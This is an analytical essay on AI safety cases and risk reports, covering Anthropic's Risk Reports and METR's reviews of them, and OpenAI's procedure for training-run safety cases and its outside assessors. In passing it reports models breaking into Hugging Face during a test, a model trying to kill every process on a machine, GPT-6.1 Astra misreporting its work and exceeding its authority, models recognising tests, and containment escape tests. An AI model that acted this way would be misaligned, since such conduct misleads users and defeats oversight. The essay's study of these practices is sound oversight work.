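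Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable". He wanted a single, concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a register of risks and kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. The armed forces or their regulator would write it, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff. He said that none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had helped with the original safety case, and very few knew it existed.

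He also proposed the new name "Risk Cases", to emphasise that they are about managing risk and not about assuming safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). His proposal resembles Redwood's, but a risk case would still require its writer to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable, while Redwood's report would not.

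The new name did not catch on. A later military manual, the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, still teaches people to write safety cases and cites the Nimrod as a warning. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether a new name would have changed what people wrote. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, the review also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

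Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house, whereas Redwood would ideally have outsiders write risk reports. These positions are closer than they look, because Haddon-Cave objected to contractors who had little practical knowledge of the equipment, and in the Nimrod's case the contractor was also judging its own design. An AI developer usually both builds and operates its model, so its staff have the practical knowledge but also the conflict of interest. Redwood's idea of an outsider who works inside the company and interviews employees is meant to provide the knowledge without the conflict.

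### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people were then recommending safety cases for the American offshore industry. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and examines how regulators use safety cases. She summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an email list for safety engineers.

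Her objection about bias is more serious than Redwood's, because she thinks bias affects reviewers as well as authors. She said most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She preferred prescriptive regulation, in which companies follow specific rules based on past experience. In another message, she argued that a company following a required process avoids confirmation bias because it does not choose which information to give the regulator. This argument goes too far, since someone still has to interpret the results, but it is a good reason for outsiders to choose some of the tests that developers must report.

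Leveson also doubted that regulators could evaluate safety cases, because they would have to understand every kind of argument that a company might use. She described a European regulator who relied on companies' risk calculations because their systems were too complex for him to understand. When she asked how he could know whether the calculations were right, he had no answer. The public could not check the arguments either, because companies keep many design details secret.

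Leveson also thought the United States had too few inspectors for a safety-case system, which would leave the industry without adequate oversight. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 qualified staff for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She added that few objective studies had compared safety cases with other approaches, and that civil aviation, which was regulated prescriptively, had one of the best safety records.

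In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson replied to her 2011 paper. He had helped to develop the British system for offshore oil and later the Australian one, so he was partly defending his own work. He accepted her point about bias and said it was why both systems rely on regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously. He thought she had paid too little attention to regulators and too much to the Nimrod, which he called a "seriously flawed safety case model". He also found no support for her claim that accident rates in offshore oil had been much higher under safety cases.

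Wilkinson pointed out that prescriptive rules also involve an unstated claim, that a company will be safe if it follows them. In offshore oil, he said, the rules could never have kept up with changes in technology. He cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically. But the review was about perceived benefits, and Wilkinson agreed with Leveson that there had been few rigorous studies, which are difficult to do because disasters that did not happen are hard to count.

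Both their points apply more strongly to AI. Leveson's rules would depend on experience, and AI developers have few catastrophic failures to learn from. Wilkinson's answer depends on regulators who understand the technology well enough to challenge the companies that build it, and such people are scarce.

Other specialists disagree about how serious the bias is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases but call this criticism credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. A contributor to Leveson's email list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias in the assessors he knew. He said some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases.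 If so, the two regulatory systems differ less in practice than Leveson suggests. Both he and Leveson, in her judgment of the published cases, were drawing on their own experience.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to reduce the bias by changing how people write the argument. In his example, an engineer treats the claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use as something to investigate rather than defend. The engineer divides it into claims about the hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before going into more detail, the engineer must look for evidence against each claim and for reasons to doubt the evidence in its favour. Independent reviewers may examine the argument at several stages. The method addresses Redwood's concern more directly than a new name would, because it requires writers to look for danger. The example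 illustrates the method but is not evidence that it reduces bias.

### Reviewers who can say no

The evidence from other industries is mainly against justifications that nobody competent has examined, and is much weaker against justification itself. The Nimrod's safety case nominally had an independent adviser, so requiring review is not enough if reviewers can approve a document without reading it. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases generally looked at the process and not the substance. A risk report would also need proper review, because a developer could leave out a hazard as easily as BAE concealed how many hazards were still open.

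Leveson's point about biased reviewers weakens this conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Reviewers can share the authors' assumptions, particularly if they have the same training or hope for more work from the company, but they can also start from the opposite assumption, as Barrett and colleagues did with DeepMind's case.

Her point about resources is harder to answer. The review of DeepMind's case took nearly 80 working days in total, and a review of Redwood's report would probably take longer because the report would cover a whole company. Reviewers can only influence a decision if they get the material well before the developer decides, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. While publication remains voluntary, public criticism may also discourage developers from sharing their safety cases at all, a risk that Barrett and colleagues raise about their own work.

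## Anthropic's published Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes reports that resemble the ones Redwood Research wants, except that the company must also state how high it thinks the risk is. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". They published two reviews with the report, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, required the company to publish such reports regularly.

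### The reporting rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers four threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons. For each threat, Anthropic has to describe how the harm could happen, what its models can do and tend to do, and how well its safeguards work. It then judges the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits of its work justify that risk.

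Anthropic must also report noteworthy lapses or changes in its safeguards since the last report, and reconsider its decisions to start using new models internally. This part of the report is close to a requirement to disclose incidents.

Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons it does not list. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to explain each one briefly. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Before July, all staff with regular security clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

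External review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in the field. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They must not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

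The chief executive and the responsible officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, so their objections would normally come too late to affect that approval. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier so that it finishes before the board and the Trust consider the report.

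Version 3.2, effective 29 April, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when the policy does not otherwise require one. The Trust also approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings, but it cannot reject an ordinary report. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* and TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both pointed out that the Trust had not yet requested a review when the second report came out in August.

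### From a staff survey to "very low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the policy, is more than 100 pages long, and about five of those pages concern automated research. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up science so much that it upsets the balance of power within or between countries, or that models with dangerous goals of their own could do the research. The report focuses on AI research, partly because faster progress there could bring the other dangers sooner.

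The report mainly covers Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show that a model lacked dangerous abilities, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

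Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card. It wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic reasons that if Opus 4.6 cannot easily do an entry-level researcher's job, it is not close to automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it infers that the model cannot automate those either. It concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is "very low", and that this would remain true if every developer had similar models and practices.

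Anthropic does state some evidence on the other side, acknowledging in the executive summary that Opus 4.6 can carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard. But the summary alone gives a more confident picture than Anthropic's other statements. In it, Anthropic says the model is "far from" being able to automate research fully, while the more detailed claim that METR quotes is only that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) had also written on its policy page that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

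The comparison of risks and benefits is brief. Anthropic says its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do useful things. The benefits it lists include informing the world about AI and making safer practices practical for other companies. The list takes up about four pages, and the overall determination less than one. Anthropic does not say in the summary how much risk these benefits could justify. It did not need to argue that competitors would create the same danger anyway, because it had already rated the risk across the industry as very low.

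### METR's review of the February report

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also used answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked in an earlier review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but did neither. METR wants future reviews to allow redactions but not a veto.

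METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with the case for it:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in important fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
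| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

The main problem is inferring "very low" from "below 50%". If every employee had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same result. METR suggests adding an answer such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage. It also doubts that employees can judge how AI affects their work, because people were bad at this in its own experiments.

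The survey's design may have pushed the answers in a reassuring direction. Anthropic told employees in the opening lines that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but saw only summaries of the conversations. To correct for misunderstandings in both directions, Anthropic would also have had to ask the other eleven respondents what they had meant.

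METR's other significant objection is that Anthropic's argument tried to rule out full automation, but AI could be dangerous before that point. Research might accelerate enormously if models ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction.

METR accepted the "very low" risk estimate largely because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it released the model. It seems to have been right about the risk, but the published evidence did not show this.

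METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one of the five employees among those who thought the model fell short, because that person never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic should have reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that assumed Anthropic would correct this passage, as METR (2026) explained on 8 May. The corrected survey result would be accurate but no stronger as evidence of a very low risk.

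Something similar happened earlier that year with a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February, received a revised one on 3 March, and expected the public text to change accordingly. So external review can improve a document even when the reviewer cannot require changes. The reviews did not lead Anthropic to withdraw either report's conclusion, and METR, at least in the later case, did not think it should.

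The policy's rules on redaction would not have drawn attention to the survey's weakness, because a count of redactions covers only what a developer deleted from its report and misses any evidence it never included. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section, but the argument still relied heavily on material that the public could not see.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

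The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is longer and closer in form to a safety case. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, one of which is that Anthropic may have underestimated how often its models recognise tests. The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that it is unaware of and that would affect their behaviour in general. Each supporting claim is weaker. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its analysis of how it trained the new ones. Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they do not share a flaw. But if models have been recognising tests for some time, both the experience with earlier models and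 the assessment of the new ones could be misleading.

Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", and Webull reports that Anthropic was less confident than before because its best tests no longer captured improvements in its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the automated research rating as unchanged, but it was "very low" in February's executive summary, so it also rose.

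The most serious disclosure was that the filters meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons had been off for about 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, and Anthropic had not noticed. As the security blog points out, this meant revising Anthropic's February assessment, which had rated the risk from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time filters among the safeguards.

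Outsiders could not have discovered this by studying the argument published in February, because it relied on a false factual premise that they could not check. METR had not reviewed the sections on weapons. The duty to report lapses in safeguards is therefore as important as the duty to explain the verdict. According to TNW, Anthropic disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, and no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

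Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that he had been wrong to be sceptical of periodic Risk Reports, since Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He added that this assumes the company is not leaving out the worst of it. At least one incident is missing from the public version. TNW reports that Claude read about the incident, considered it important, and said that Anthropic could publish it in some form.

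METR reviewed two sections of the August report on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had a veto. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November. It could still redact this review, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered.

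In this second review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic had concluded that they had not.

### The temptation not to find

Earlier versions of the policy imposed demanding requirements after such a finding. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If a model crossed the old threshold for AI research, the company also had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misalignment and explaining how it had dealt with them.

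Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report, says one reason for the redesign was the company's own incentives. A company is tempted to avoid a finding that would trigger a burdensome duty. It can do this without lying, for example by choosing a survey answer that covers everything below 50%, or by asking only the worried employees to reconsider.

The redesign removes part of this temptation, because a Risk Report is due every few months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, after finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold. This meant that less would depend on a disputed yes-or-no judgment. The August report also fits Karnofsky's argument, since Anthropic raised several of its ratings and volunteered an embarrassing failure. But it rated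 none of these threats above "low", so the report does not show how candid the company would be about a high risk.

Some of the temptation remains, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "highly capable", and that decision can make external review compulsory. It also controls the definitions, and it changed two of them shortly before it had to apply them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for new weapons at a model that could "significantly help" threat actors make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. On 26 May Anthropic changed this to a model that can substitute for the scarce experts such work now requires. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it said could significantly help well-resourced actors but had not crossed the new threshold. The new threshold requires a more demanding kind of help, but the damage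 only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old one. Anthropic says the new threshold tracks the danger better.

Anthropic changed the threshold for AI research on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. Under version 3.1, AI progress counted as dramatically accelerated if it was twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, provided automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly.

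Suppose an index of AI capability used to rise by at most 10 points a year. Other sources of progress have since weakened, so the index would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but it still rises by 10 with it. Under the old rule, the required rate is 2 × 5 = 10, which the models meet. The new rule also requires the rate to reach 2 × 10 = 20, so the models do not meet it.

Anthropic justifies the change by saying that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend can be a sign that progress will stay steady. This is reasonable, and the company recorded the change publicly. But a lab where AI already doubles the pace of research may now not have to declare anything. A company that defines the threshold, applies it and faces the consequences of crossing it will find it hard to convince outsiders that a late change was purely technical.

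Another way to deal with the problem Karnofsky describes is to keep the burdensome duty but let someone else make the finding that triggers it. METR's disagreement over the July models shows that an outside group with enough access can reach its own view, though that view does not currently trigger any duty under the policy.

### A report without a duty to stop

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a list of complaints about Anthropic. In it, Nathan Calvin, who does investigative work on AI safety, says that version 3 of the policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. On this view, a Risk Report explains a decision without constraining it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The policy gives another reason, which is that if one careful developer paused while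 others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this kind of argument and that its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

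Neither commitment covers the case that most worries critics, in which a less careful competitor is close behind. Anthropic could find that industry-wide risk was high and still continue. It would have to report its efforts to get governments to act and, as explained in the first section, might need approval from the board and the Trust.

That approval constrains Anthropic, since either body could refuse, but it is required only if Anthropic has judged the risk to be high. If the rating is "low", the chief executive and the responsible officer decide. The incentive Karnofsky identified has therefore partly moved from the capability thresholds to the overall rating, which has no published numerical definition and is at least as easy to adjust.

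The reports do constrain Anthropic in a weaker way. When it describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep following that description or track and report noteworthy changes. The company could still drop a precaution openly, but it would be harder to do so without telling anyone.

### When the reports appear

A system card appears with a new model, when customers and governments most want to know about it, but the developer has to finish the card in time for the release. A fixed schedule separates the analysis from the launch, but it can also be too tight. Anthropic once had to complete comprehensive tests every three months, and found that testing so often made its teams test less thoroughly. It changed the interval to six months in 2024.

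Periodic reports go out of date quickly. Anthropic may set a report's cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. Its 14 August report used the full 30 days, covering models as of 15 July and leaving out Claude Opus 5, which the company released in between. With six months between reports and up to 30 days from cut-off to publication, a model released just after a cut-off date could be missing from Risk Reports for about seven months.

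External reviews take even longer. METR's second review of the August report appeared 16 weeks after the cut-off date. Its review of the February report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out.

Anthropic fills some of these gaps with separate analyses, which it publishes when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card can serve as this analysis.

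Periodic reports are most useful for models that the company uses only internally, which may never get a system card. The August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests that it might be specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release. A company may also use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. The February report names Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. This may have been correct when Anthropic completed the analysis, but the report soon no longer described the models that mattered most for the company's internal risk.

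If an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model meets this condition, so a slow or reluctant determination postpones the deadline. Counting from the first day of internal use would prevent this delay, but Anthropic would sometimes have to publish before it understood the model well.

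## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Most of the documents discussed so far concern models that developers have finished training. But a model can do damage before that, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". On 28 September it proposed a general procedure for such decisions.

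OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability and are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. A team could therefore follow the guidelines with a document that falls short of a safety case.

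The idea of justifying training as well as release predates OpenAI's guidelines. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which included training it. OpenAI's guidelines are narrower. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

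### Who can stop a run

The documentation has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The guidelines also set out how people inside the company should challenge the argument. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
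2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Several senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can refuse the run.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security weakness, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

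A written dissent would have been useful earlier in 2026. Months before the models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes such concerns seriously.

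A duty to reply would not have been enough, because the employees did get a reply. The new procedure also sends the dissent and the reply to people who can refuse the run. An executive who answered a warning about monitoring with "we have a deadline" would have to expect the head of safety to read that answer.

The procedure also depends on someone being willing to write a frank dissent. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a colleague who shares the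 researchers' suspicion may write a milder dissent, and the reviewers couldn't know what it left out.

The veto is a larger change. Under the rules OpenAI announced in April 2025, an internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the final decision. Now one reviewer can stop a run even if everyone else wants to continue.

The protection this gives depends on how independently the reviewers judge a case. Suppose three reviewers would each reject a flawed case half the time. The case would get past all three one time in eight if they judged independently, but half the time if the second and third followed the first. OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company, and some may report to others. In July the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).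 A head of safety who reports to a vice president of research might hesitate to veto that person's training run.

OpenAI also wants the senior leaders in charge of a training run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants their performance reviews to reflect this. This should make them more careful about what they sign, but it could also make them slower to admit problems unless the company rewards early reports. They will also still have schedules to meet. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

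### Reasons that stay inside the company

Under the guidelines, 卜淑情 reports, OpenAI would follow a serious incident of misalignment by publishing the findings of its investigation, a review of what went wrong, and the changes it made. It would also give affected outsiders notice as soon as possible, which the government lacked in the Medicare case. The public would therefore learn why a safety argument had failed, but the rule doesn't cover the safety cases themselves, so the arguments that OpenAI accepted might never be published.

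Keeping a safety case internal has advantages. Its readers can stop the training run, and they read it before deciding whether to do so. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no such influence.

An internal case can also use evidence that a company could not safely publish. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that during training the company is less certain of a model's alignment and relies more on containment and monitoring. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. A safety case for training is therefore mostly a control argument, and the best evidence for or against it is a record of how models have escaped and what the monitors missed. Publishing that record before repairing the weaknesses would help attackers, and perhaps also later models that learned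 about the safeguards from their training data.

Outsiders who see only the outcome of a safety case cannot find mistakes that insiders share. If one of OpenAI's cases contains an assumption as weak as DeepMind's about employees, only OpenAI's staff can notice it.

In many cases outsiders would not see an outcome, since a run that passes review simply continues. Suppose OpenAI announced that its reviewers had approved ten runs in a row. All ten cases might have been strong, the dissents might have led the teams to fix problems first, or the reviewers might approve everything they receive. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how the dissents rated the risk and what the teams changed in response. OpenAI could publish much of this without describing any weakness in its security.

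OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for any training run by December 2026. In its November post, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow down releases. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It is less definite about who checks the results, saying that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group and that the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them.

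Under the September guidelines, this committee can read the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee has, at least on paper, an effective right of approval that includes halting a release. The committee could therefore halt a release because of an internal safety case, which the public couldn't do with a published one. Outsiders also cannot see whether it has done so.

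#### The outside assessors

OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. It signed the agreements on 16 November and says the work will complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the organisations can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and OpenAI's researchers, depending on what they are assessing.

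Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

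These claims could serve as the upper part of a safety case. If Apollo rejected one of them, readers who had not seen OpenAI's argument would still learn something about its strength. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so readers may have to trust its judgement on the most sensitive points. Mowshowitz welcomes the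 choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published its guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The guidelines did not apply because this was a decision about release, but the decision still shows which reasons OpenAI gives in public when it decides that a model is not safe enough.

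Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with the newspaper, which Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also exceeded its authority more often, for instance by continuing a task without asking permission or by using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

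Jain gave no test scores in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the results elsewhere. System cards accompany released models, so an interview may be the only public record of a withheld one. The results would be useful because OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model. Other developers might also want to know how a model could become more deceptive within a month of its predecessor's release.

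Altman gave a more commercial explanation on television. According to Mowshowitz, he treated withholding the model as a normal business decision, since it would not have been good for users. OpenAI's November post cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both explanations can be true, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its work. But if the model was also a poor product, OpenAI gave up less by withholding it, and the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

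OpenAI applied the same standards when it decided to release GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. It said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It credited changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the way it graded the model's behaviour. It also published results from a new set of alignment tests, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Outsiders could therefore examine OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra in a way they could not examine its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

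In both cases OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, which does not show how much misbehaviour the company would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 4. If GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 7, it would be worse than its predecessor but better than a model OpenAI had already released, and the company would have raised its standard. If it did so in 15, it would have failed the old standard too. Jain's explanation is consistent with both possibilities, and readers would need the results to know which was true.

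Comparing a model with earlier ones can also hide a change elsewhere. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far even though it was harder to monitor. A monitor partly relies on a model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour, so when the reasoning reveals less, good test results are less reassuring. OpenAI may have had a good argument that the better behaviour outweighed the weaker monitoring. A safety case would have had to include that argument, which the comparison with earlier models leaves out.

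### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. He does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Several of his objections concern people and events that the procedure leaves out.

He wants more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, because the current reviewers all come from one level of management. Technical staff would probably notice different problems than executives would, and board members don't have to meet a launch schedule. More vetoes would also stop more safe runs, although a needless delay usually does less harm than an escape.

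Mowshowitz also worries about how the guidelines handle residual risk. They ask for a complete account of it, and he objects to what he calls "the enumeration pattern". He does not elaborate, but the usual problem with such lists is that a team can deal with every risk it has written down and still miss the one that matters, as OpenAI did with its repairs in early July. The guidelines best address this problem by including a dissent, whose author is supposed to look for what the team overlooked.

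His most practical suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for tactical reasons. If OpenAI counted attempts, such as the failed effort by one of its models to stop every process on a machine, reviewers would see evidence of a model's inclinations before it did damage.

Mowshowitz also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks OpenAI should be allowed to train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if such a guarantee is hard to give, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the damage stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but not if the damage had no limit.

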